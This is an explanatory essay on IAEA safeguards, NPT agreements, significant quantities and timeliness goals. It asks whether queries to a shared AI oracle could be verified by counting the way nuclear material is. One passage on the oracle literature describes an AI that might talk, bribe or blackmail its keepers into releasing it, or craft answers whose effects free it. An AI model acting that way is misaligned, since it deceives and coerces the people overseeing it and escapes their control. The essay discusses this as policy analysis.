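# Material accountancy in IAEA safeguards, and whether questions to a shared AI advisor could be counted the same way

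## What nuclear safeguards check, and the case of a shared AI advisor

Nuclear safeguards are the measurements, records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states have not taken uranium or plutonium out of civilian use to make weapons. The core method is material accountancy, in which a plant's operator measures and records what enters a defined area, what leaves it and what remains. Inspectors then compare these records with the material present. They can do this without knowing what a government wants, because they are checking whether the material is where the government says it is.

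Many other technologies have both peaceful and military uses, and a rule that allows only the peaceful uses is easy to write but hard to check. Artificial intelligence is a recent example. If several governments shared an AI system more capable than any human expert and agreed to consult it only for civilian purposes, each would want a way to check on the others. It is an open question whether inspectors could count anything about the governments' questions the way they count uranium.

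Nuclear technology is "dual-use", meaning that the same equipment and material can supply a power station or a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium weapons. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the defunct 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67 per cent, that Iran had about 440 kg at 60 per cent before the war of June 2025, and that a bomb needs 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all three levels. Most of the separation work comes early, because at low enrichment a plant has to process a large mass of uranium-238 to gain a little uranium-235. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the work needed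 to make weapon-grade material. Plutonium is also dual-use. Reactors that burn uranium fuel produce it as they run, and a chemical plant can extract it for fresh fuel or for a warhead.

### The treaty and the bodies behind it

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets out the terms of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, article by article. Five countries (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state agrees not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, it accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium, in the forms that safeguards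 cover) in all its peaceful nuclear activities.

In return, Article IV confirms that all parties have an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand over weapons or help others to make them, and all parties promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Under Article IV, a state may legally build an enrichment plant that would bring it close to a weapon, so its neighbours have to rely on the inspections.

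The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty. Its Statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it provides does not further any military purpose. The Statute also requires it to observe states' sovereign rights and act within its agreements with them. It therefore has no general right to enter a country, and its inspectors can enter a plant only under an agreement the state has signed.

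Three bodies share enforcement of safeguards. The IAEA's secretariat, headed by Director General Rafael Grossi, employs the inspectors and draws a conclusion for each state every year. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, approves safeguards agreements, reviews the secretariat's yearly report and decides whether a state has broken its obligations. If it finds that one has, it reports the state to the United Nations Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions.

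Iran is an example of all three. Inspectors left the country after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report on Iran in 20 years. A month later, Arab News reported, Grossi told the Council that his agency still could not verify that there had been no diversion, meaning removal of safeguarded material from peaceful use. Tehran called the Board's decision political and unlawful. Because the Board is a committee of governments, a state that dislikes a decision can always call it political, but that complaint has less force the more closely the decision follows from something inspectors measured or asked to measure.

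### Three kinds of agreement

Article III requires a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has told the IAEA about it. The IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), limits the agreement's purpose to verifying that the material has not gone into nuclear explosives.

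An *item-specific agreement* covers only the items it lists, such as one reactor or one consignment of fuel. Such agreements date from before the NPT, when a supplier might sell a reactor on condition that the buyer let the IAEA inspect it. Under the IAEA's older safeguards document, from the 1960s, the agency applies safeguards when all the parties to a supply arrangement request them, or when a state requests them for some of its own activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have such agreements. A state can make material for weapons at a plant outside the list without breaching the agreement.

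The five nuclear-weapon states, which Article III does not oblige to accept safeguards, use a *voluntary offer agreement*. Each has offered some of its civilian facilities, the IAEA selects a few of them for inspection, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards under the agreement's terms. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明* (2026), a summary of the IAEA's statement for 2024, puts the number of selected facilities at ten across all five countries. Safeguards are therefore close to symbolic for these states, and the system applies mainly to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons.

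### The scale of the work

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. Its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news summary of the IAEA's report for that year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua counts 191 states, probably because it includes North Korea, which has an agreement on paper but where the IAEA has been unable to carry out safeguards since April 2009, according to JAEA.

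Inspectors have little time on site to check these figures. Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 and visited more than 1,300 places. That comes to about eleven days a year for each place, including travel. For the rest of the year, inspectors rely on the state's own records and on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last visit.

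The IAEA counts nuclear material in a unit called the significant quantity. Its safeguards statement for 2023 (IAEA, 2024) defines this as the approximate amount from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The unit lets the IAEA add plutonium in one country to low-enriched uranium in another, weighting each by how much a bomb would take.

The yearly conclusions vary in strength. For 2025 the IAEA reached its strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 states. For 95 others it reached that conclusion only for declared material. Of these, 63 had in force an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement giving inspectors more information and wider access, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. The other 32 had no such protocol. The IAEA reached no conclusion for eleven states with little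 or no nuclear material because they still used an early form of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection. The EU (2026) noted in its June statement to the Board that the IAEA had also been unable to draw any conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. At the end of 2025 three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, which leaves one.

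### Purpose tests and quantity tests

A customs rule on tobacco can test either purpose or quantity. Under a purpose test, travellers may bring in tobacco for their own use but not for sale, so a breach depends on what the tobacco is for. The officer has to judge what the traveller intends, and can only ask questions, watch for signs of nervousness and guess. Under a quantity test, travellers may bring in 200 cigarettes and no more. The officer opens the bag and counts, and a colleague who counts the same bag will get the same number, whatever the traveller says.

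The quantity test can misjudge a traveller's intent. A heavy smoker who packs 300 cigarettes for a long holiday breaks the rule, while someone who plans to sell 200 to friends does not. Customs services accept these errors because smuggling that costs the treasury significant money involves many cigarettes, so counting catches most of the smuggling they care about, and because they can defend a count to a court or an angry traveller.

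The NPT contains rules about use and rules that inspectors can check by counting. Its prohibitions on weapons and permissions for peaceful purposes concern use, but most of what inspectors do under it resembles counting. After the United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June 2026, IAEA chief Grossi told reporters in Tokyo that "intentions are not enough" and that a strong verification system had to be in place. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he wanted a first visit to establish whether the IAEA's seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing. Inspectors can answer both questions without forming an opinion of the Iranian government.

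### A shared advisor

Suppose several states jointly run a question-answering AI that is more capable than any human expert. Each state may consult it, but all agree to ask only civilian questions. Each wants the advisor's help in developing medicines, crops and materials, and each fears that another member will use it to get ahead in weapons. As in the NPT, the members would get access to a powerful technology in return for a promise about its use, and they would need some assurance that the others were keeping that promise.

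The idea of an AI that only answers questions comes from the AI safety literature, which calls such a system an "oracle". Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, discussed it at length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an oracle as a system that its makers have confined, or "boxed", so that it can affect the outside world only by giving answers over a single output channel. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that such a system can act only through the person who reads its answers, so it might safely help researchers with hard problems, including the safe design of less confined systems.

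The danger discussed in that literature is the oracle itself. If it had aims of its own, it might talk, bribe or blackmail its keepers into releasing it, or choose answers whose distant effects would free it. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, thought the approach only moderately promising and likely to work for a short period at best. The shared-advisor case makes the generous assumption that the oracle answers honestly and stays confined. Even then, if an oracle can act only through its users, it is as dangerous as the people who consult it, so the members have to watch one another.

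A rule about purposes gives members little they can check. Few people would call "How do we cure cancer?", Miller and colleagues' example of a question for an oracle, military. But a company that makes reactor fuel and a weapons programme could both ask how to make a centrifuge rotor spin faster without breaking, in the same words, and the advisor would give both the same answer. A member can attach a statement of purpose, but this is easy to falsify. Even a sincere statement can mislead, because the ministry that asked in good faith can pass the answer to the army five years later. Reading each other's questions in full doesn't help members much either. Two of them can study the same transcript and disagree about its purpose, and neither can inspect the motives of the government that asked. The members could train the advisor to refuse military questions, but then they would have to trust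 its judgment of purposes in place of their own.

Inspectors cannot measure the purpose of a question, so people who want to enforce a civilian-only rule look for something they can count. They could count the questions a state asks, the length of the answers, or the computation used to produce them. Proposals for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA have mostly started with computation. In early work on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested containing the machine by restricting it to yes-or-no answers, which convey at most one bit of information per question. States that share an advisor need a quantity that one member could declare and the others could measure, and whose excess or shortfall would be evidence of military use even if nobody knew why the questions had been asked.

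## Why inspectors verify material and not intentions

Governments wrote rules about the purpose of nuclear work before they settled on counting nuclear material. The IAEA's Statute and the first safeguards agreements forbade any military use of what a country received. Most NPT members now have a narrower check instead, which inspectors can carry out with scales and account books. The diplomats who drafted it in 1970 and 1971 had several reasons for wanting it, and the difficulty of knowing a government's intentions was only one.

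### The 1946 plan

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, had a panel of scientists and businessmen, chaired by David Lilienthal, study how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the fact that civilian and military atomic work share most of their steps. If governments only promised not to make bombs, each would have nothing but the others' word, and the fear that a neighbour was cheating would be a reason to cheat.

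The panel considered inspection first and rejected it as the main safeguard. It reasoned that inspectors would have to know as much as the plant's operators. An agency that only policed the industry would fall behind it, and its inspectors couldn't look for a device whose working principle they didn't know. The panel also expected friction. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the kind that enriched uranium at the time, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also see industrial secrets, which the panel thought Americans would resent as much as anybody. Each inquiry would officially express doubt about a nation's good faith in front of its own citizens.

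Much of this trouble arises because inspectors have to find out what people intend to do. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a rule that made this unnecessary. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the reactors and enrichment plants. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors have to find out what happens to the ore. But if only the Authority may mine it, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", and a mine that anyone else opens is a warning, whatever the owner claims it is for. The panel wrote that any workable plan needed "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" that came early enough for other countries to act. Acheson's committee agreed, and its covering letter to the official print, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), preferred an agency that also built and ran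 facilities to one with "merely police-like powers".

The United Nations took up the question that year but could not agree on an international body. Instead, countries that exported reactors and fuel asked each buyer to declare that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, and some sent their own inspectors to check (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

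This was the kind of promise the panel had distrusted. The NPT also left reactors and enrichment plants in national hands, subject to inspection, an arrangement the panel had considered and rejected. But under both the treaty's safeguards and the panel's plan, a country can break the rule by a visible act, and nobody has to establish why it did so. Under the panel's plan that act was opening a mine, and under the NPT it is removing material that is still listed in the accounts.

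### Agreements that forbid any military purpose

The IAEA's 1956 Statute has a purpose test. A state must not use the materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that the IAEA supplies "in such a way as to further any military purpose". The IAEA's first safeguards document, from 1961, defined diversion in almost the same words. Carlson and colleagues point out that it did not list forbidden purposes because every military purpose was forbidden.

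The item-specific agreements that still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan follow a later version, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), and a state under one of them must tell the IAEA a good deal about purposes. It must report how it has used each plant and, as far as possible, what work it plans there next. When a transfer significantly changes the amount of material at a plant, the state has two weeks to report the amount, the type and the "intended use". The Board must consider how far the help a country receives could serve a military purpose before it decides which safeguards should apply.

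In practice, inspectors still did a lot of counting. Most early agreements covered reactors and their fuel. If inspectors could confirm that the fuel was still at the reactor, they could conclude that nobody had diverted it. They also had to make sure that the operator was not putting undeclared uranium in the core to make plutonium. The purpose test was harder to apply to things with no stock to measure, such as technical drawings, because an inventory can't show whether an army has read them. Buechler (1983), in *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper for an IAEA training course, wrote that the agency had to judge in each case whether its checks on nuclear material were enough to cover the equipment, facilities or information in the same agreement.

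The two kinds of agreement can also treat the same act differently. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may lawfully put uranium in a submarine reactor or a military satellite, or make armour-piercing shells from depleted uranium. Each of these uses would be a breach if the uranium came under an item-specific agreement.

A ban on military purposes also leaves room for argument about what is military. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. If the explosion was peaceful, a promise not to further any military purpose arguably did not cover it. According to the IAEA's glossary, item-specific agreements since 1975 have therefore also banned the manufacture of any nuclear explosive device. Whether a device is a nuclear explosive is a matter of physics, so a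 government can no longer escape the rule by claiming a peaceful purpose.

### The committee of 1970–71

When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967, Article III, on safeguards, was still blank. The final version's stated aim is to prevent the diversion of "nuclear energy" to weapons, but it applies safeguards only to nuclear material. The treaty does not explain the difference. Carlson and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the narrower wording reflects what the IAEA could verify at the time, and add that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material.

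The treaty now required safeguards on everything, but the existing system covered only listed items. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board set up a committee, open to all member states, to work out what the new agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part in the committee, which met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971. The Board approved its text, INFCIRC/153, on 20 April 1971.

In *Safeguards*, a set of participants' accounts in the IAEA's magazine, West Germany's representative in Vienna, Ungerer (1971), described how far apart the delegations were. Several states with little or no nuclear industry had already ratified the treaty and wanted a quick result, and some delegations would have been content with the existing safeguards. States with a large nuclear industry had signed but would not ratify until they saw a satisfactory agreement. They feared that the treaty, which already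 set them apart from the nuclear-weapon states, would also put their civilian industries at a disadvantage. They had considerable bargaining power because the treaty would have meant much less without them.

Ungerer listed the limits on inspection that the industrial states had obtained. Inspectors would normally check a plant only at strategic points that the state and the IAEA had chosen together. The amount of inspection was capped, and the state had a say in which inspectors came. The IAEA would receive only the information it needed and would keep it secret. I.P. Morokhov, the Soviet member of the Board, praised the same limits, so the superpowers had not simply put up with the industrial states' demands.

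Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, explained the technical idea behind the limits. He wanted safeguards to be different from spying. They had to make diversion risky enough that states would not try it, which did not require catching anyone in the act. He thought the best method was a statistical evaluation of the flow of material through the whole fuel cycle, and that occasional observations by human inspectors might not be the most reliable evidence. The cycle could be divided into blocks, leaving normal business and trade secrets inside each block undisturbed.

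Material accountancy appeals to companies because a competitor who learns that 500 kg of uranium entered a plant and 498 kg came out has learned little about how the plant works. The method depended on good instruments, which engineers were working on while the diplomats negotiated. In July 1970, a few weeks after the committee began, the IAEA held a symposium at Karlsruhe in West Germany. The proceedings, *Safeguards Techniques*, fill more than one volume.

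The 1971 accounts come from people who had just negotiated the text and wanted it to succeed. Still, Ungerer, Imai and Morokhov wrote mostly about secrets, sovereignty, cost and equal treatment, and hardly at all about whether anyone can judge a government's motives. Counting appealed to them mainly because it was less intrusive. People who later worked with the text argued more clearly that counting spares inspectors an impossible judgment. Imai also admitted that delegates had not always agreed on what the text meant, and that much would depend on how the IAEA and each state filled in the details.

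### What the agreement lets inspectors ask

Paragraph 1 of the IAEA's model agreement requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. Both paragraphs limit safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. On a plain reading, the IAEA may not use its access to find out anything else, such as what other work the defence ministry is doing.

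Paragraphs 4 to 9 contain most of the protections that Ungerer described. The IAEA must avoid hampering the state's economic development or interfering unduly in the running of its plants. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs about the nuclear material and the plant features that affect safeguards. If the state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on the state's premises and leave it there. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and it may share specific findings only with the Board and with staff who need them for their work. The state can object to a particular inspector, although the Board may step in if repeated refusals impede inspections. Several of these protections were already in the item-specific system, but combining them with a duty to cover all of a country's material was new.

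Under paragraph 7, the state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them, partly through independent measurements. Paragraph 6 directs the IAEA to follow the flow of material with instruments at strategic points, to use random sampling, and to concentrate on material that could readily be turned into a weapon. How closely inspectors look therefore depends largely on the material's physical form and location. Under paragraph 6 alone, a government with a good reputation that holds separated plutonium would get more attention than one with a bad reputation that holds only natural uranium.

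Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as complements. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. A material balance area is a part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The result is a weight with a margin of error, so another inspector with better instruments can show that the first inspector was wrong.

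The agreement still refers to purpose. The word "peaceful" in its first two paragraphs limits what inspectors cover. Safeguards can end on uranium that a state wants to use in alloys or ceramics. Mining and ore processing are also exempt, so the 1946 panel's clearest danger signal falls outside the system.

The largest exception is paragraph 14, which lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that the NPT allows, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA which activity the material is for, confirm that it has not promised elsewhere to use the material only peacefully, and promise not to make nuclear explosives from it while it is outside safeguards. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but under paragraph 14(c) its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and receives no classified knowledge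 of it. It is told the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The drafters seem to have thought that an international agency could not examine a secret military programme, and they kept the agency out of it. The IAEA would therefore know how much uranium a state had taken for its submarines but would have to take the state's word that the uranium was in them. Here the system relies on a promise about purpose, which counting is supposed to make unnecessary. Carlson and colleagues reported in 2020 that no state had yet used the paragraph and nobody had approved a model for the arrangements it requires.

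### "For purposes unknown"

Under paragraph 28, the objective of the IAEA's procedures is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use, whether to nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The procedures should also deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Paragraphs 1 and 2 mention only diversion to nuclear explosives.

Suppose a fuel plant's books list 40 drums of enriched uranium, but inspectors find 39, and the operator has no record of the missing drum leaving and cannot say where it is. If diversion meant only diversion to weapons, the IAEA would have to trace the drum to a weapons workshop, which would be secret and which it might have no right to enter. Because the definition also includes "purposes unknown", a removal from peaceful use that nobody can explain is enough. Buechler concluded in the training paper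 that the agency does not have to determine what anyone did with diverted material. The agency also does not aim to determine who was responsible, so it does not have to work out whether the drum went to a government laboratory or to a thief. Carlson and colleagues argue that without "purposes unknown" the IAEA would have to prove manufacture, which they think would probably be impracticable.

Paragraph 19 shifts the burden of proof further by letting the Board report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Grossi told the Council almost exactly this about Iran in October 2026. The IAEA does not have to show that diversion took place, so a state can be reported for losing its records or keeping inspectors out.

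This is less harsh than it may seem because the Board does not have to act on every discrepancy. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. However, the state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration, as it can with most other disputes under the agreement.

Safeguards still involve some judgment about purpose. Carlson and colleagues think the IAEA should report an apparent diversion to the Board when it has made reasonable efforts to investigate, the state has not given a reasonable explanation, and a weapons purpose is plausible in the circumstances. Someone has to decide what is reasonable and plausible, but only after a measurement or a refusal, and without having to prove a weapons purpose.

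### Is counting better than judging?

The case for counting material rests on several claims, and most of them are weaker than they first appear.

One reason inspectors verify material is that they can observe it directly, while roughly the powers that states have been willing to give the IAEA are too limited for establishing intentions. Courts infer intentions all the time, and a weapons programme leaves traces that an inspector should not ignore, such as unusual purchases or army officers in a civilian laboratory. But a court can summon witnesses and seize papers, whereas the IAEA enters a country by agreement and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The 1946 panel had imagined inspectors who could question anyone, and expected the resentment they caused to wreck the system. States later gave the IAEA somewhat more power in the Additional Protocol, which also gave it more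 information to judge.

Intentions can also change. A government may sincerely want only electricity, and lose power next year to one that wants a bomb. Plutonium in a store remains usable either way, so a record of the amount is still useful after the change. But a correct count does nothing to prevent the change. A state can declare every gram, build up a large stock in full view of the inspectors, and then decide to use it. Under paragraph 26, its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it belongs to the NPT. The United States, Britain and Canada conceded in their Agreed Declaration of November 1945 that no safeguards could guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression". The count still gives other governments an idea of how many weapons the state could make if it changed its mind, and some warning if it starts to move the material.

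A third claim is that judging motives turns every inspection into an accusation. Telling a government that its reactor is meant for bombs amounts to calling it a liar, whereas telling it that a drum is missing only requires it to account for the drum, which the operator may then find. Counting may only delay the accusation, though. When the Board has to decide whether an explanation is good enough, 35 governments are again judging another government's honesty, and their alliances affect their judgment. Counting does narrow the dispute, because a state that wants to clear itself knows what it has to produce. It helps much less when the state has shut inspectors out, because there is no recent count to dispute and the argument turns to why the state is refusing.

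States also find a rule easier to accept when it is the same for everybody. Imai thought complete equality of treatment was essential, and plutonium can be measured the same way in Japan as in Sweden. But the NPT itself is unequal, because it does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Ungerer wrote in 1971 that the industrial states would lose their fear of discrimination entirely only when the nuclear-weapon states had adequate safeguards on their own peaceful material. That condition is still far from met, since the IAEA now selects only about ten facilities across all five countries. The system offers equal measurement among states that have made the same promise, which was enough to get the industrial states to join but still leaves them with a legitimate complaint.

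The approach also depends on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material, which is why a count of material can stand in for a judgment about weapons. If there were another way to make one, even a perfect count would be little evidence that a state was not building weapons.

Material accountancy misses some of the work of making a weapon. Physicists can calculate how a bomb would behave, or test its conventional explosives around a core of ordinary metal, without moving any nuclear material. Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture nuclear weapons, and it is arguable how much of this work counts as manufacture. Either way, the accounts do not change, and an inspector who checks them will find nothing wrong. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) named three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or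 uranium-235, and making a weapon from them. It called any activity that solved one of these problems dangerous, and applied this to weapon-making facilities even where there was some control over the material. The safeguards in INFCIRC/153 apply to the material, so weapon design falls largely outside them.

Defenders of counting can reply that a state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon, however good its physicists are. If all of that material is under safeguards, taking it will leave a gap in the accounts. This reply depends on the IAEA knowing about all the material. In the 1970s inspectors had few means of finding a wholly secret programme. According to Carlson and colleagues, the view at the time was that no state would let inspectors roam its territory looking for one. The IAEA expected governments to pass on what their own intelligence services found.

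Even complete accounts give less warning if a state has already designed the weapon, tested the parts and built the workshops, because after removing the material it needs only to process it and put it in the weapon. The IAEA allows for some of this preparation by assuming that a state which diverts material may already have secret plants to process it. Under that assumption, the time between the removal and a weapon depends mostly on the kind and amount of material taken.

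## Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Under paragraph 28 of its model agreement, the IAEA must detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time. The agreement does not specify how many kilograms are significant or how many days count as good time. The IAEA needs both figures to decide whether a 200-gram shortfall is a matter for the plant's bookkeeper or for the Board, and whether the next inspection should come in a month or a year. It therefore set a significant quantity (SQ), which is an amount of material, and a timeliness goal, which is the target time for detecting its removal. Specialists have disputed the values from the start.

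### How much material is significant

The SQ, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allows for the material that a workshop unavoidably loses while making weapon parts. The IAEA gives these values in its 2022 glossary:

| Material | Type | One significant quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
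| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High-enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Indirect-use material needs one or the other. Thorium, for example, cannot be used in a bomb until a reactor has turned some of it into uranium-233. Depleted uranium is the material left over after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235.

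One SQ of enriched uranium is defined by its uranium-235 content, so its total weight depends on the enrichment. Below 20 per cent enrichment, one SQ contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which means 1,500 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent (75 / 0.05). From 20 per cent upwards, one SQ contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so it weighs 125 kg at 20 per cent and about 42 kg at 60 per cent. The 440 kg that Iran held at 60 per cent before June 2025 was therefore more than ten SQs.

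Because the SQ value changes at 20 per cent enrichment, 375 kg of uranium counts as about one SQ at 19.9 per cent and as three at 20 per cent, although the two materials are almost identical.

An SQ is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction and which varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, writes that people often wrongly describe an SQ as the minimum needed for a bomb, or as the amount in one bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The IAEA's figure does not mean that 7 kg of plutonium is harmless.

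### How soon inspectors should notice

The timeliness goals are based on the *conversion time*, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium metal needs only shaping, but plutonium in spent fuel must first be separated from intensely radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further.

To estimate these times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates leave out the time to move the material to the secret plant and to assemble the weapon. The IAEA applied these assumptions to every state in the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, because it could not rule out that any given state had the necessary plants.

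*Detection time* is the time inspectors have to notice a step towards a weapon, such as the removal of material, before the state completes the route. It should roughly match the conversion time. The timeliness goals are the targets that the IAEA set for each category of material. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes them from an earlier edition of the glossary, and they compare with the current conversion times as follows:

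| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

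The IAEA may accept longer timeliness goals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, because such a state would have to build secret plants before it could use any material it diverted.

### From the numbers to an inspection schedule

The IAEA has had a goal with two components at each plant. The quantity component covers the checks that inspectors need to conclude that nobody has removed one SQ or more over the whole accounting period, which is usually a year according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. These checks are meant to catch a slow diversion, in which a state takes a little at a time. The timeliness component covers the more frequent checks that would reveal an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes one SQ in a single action.

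Suppose a state has a fuel plant with 150 tonnes of uranium at 5 per cent, a reactor with 80 tonnes of spent fuel in its pond, and a laboratory with oxide powder that contains 20 kg of plutonium. The fuel plant holds 100 SQs, and the pond holds about 100 because spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is roughly 1 per cent plutonium. The laboratory holds 2.5. All three need a full check of their stock once a year. The timeliness goals add about three more checks at the pond and eleven at the laboratory, so the laboratory is checked most often even though it holds the fewest SQs. Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid a full recount at each extra check.

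The amount of material at a site also affects whether the shorter goal matters there. If the laboratory had only 6 kg of plutonium, nobody could take a whole SQ from it in one action. The IAEA still pays attention to such a site because a state could combine small amounts from several places. It may also treat the removal of a large share of the stock as abrupt, even if the amount is less than one SQ.

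Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the staff to do much better. Between 1987 and 2010 the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold, while inspection days stayed about the same. Heinonen adds that the IAEA in practice gives more weight to the quantity component. It still had minimum goals for both quantity and timeliness in 2017, but according to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, its annual safeguards report no longer gave the results. Without them, a government reading the report can't easily judge how much checking supports a favourable conclusion.

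### Where the values came from

The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to supply the missing figures. According to Cochran, the panel spent several years deciding that it needed numbers for the amount, the time, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it submitted provisional estimates for planning and evaluating inspections, which the IAEA accepted as guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA has cited a 1967 United Nations report on nuclear weapons as a source for the direct-use amounts.

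A declassified American paper gives a less orderly picture of the same year. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) told the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian regulator, about a cable that the State Department had sent in October 1977 without the NRC's clearance. The cable proposed 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, 25 kg of uranium-235 in more enriched uranium, 75 kg in less enriched uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium, and said that 100 kg would also be acceptable instead of 75 kg. Shea and Smith wrote that the figures came mainly from the US arms control agency, that no formal study supported them, and that nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with one another.

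The advisory group had members from other countries and had been working for years, so the American paper does not establish how the group chose its own values. But the IAEA's main figures are the same as the cable's.

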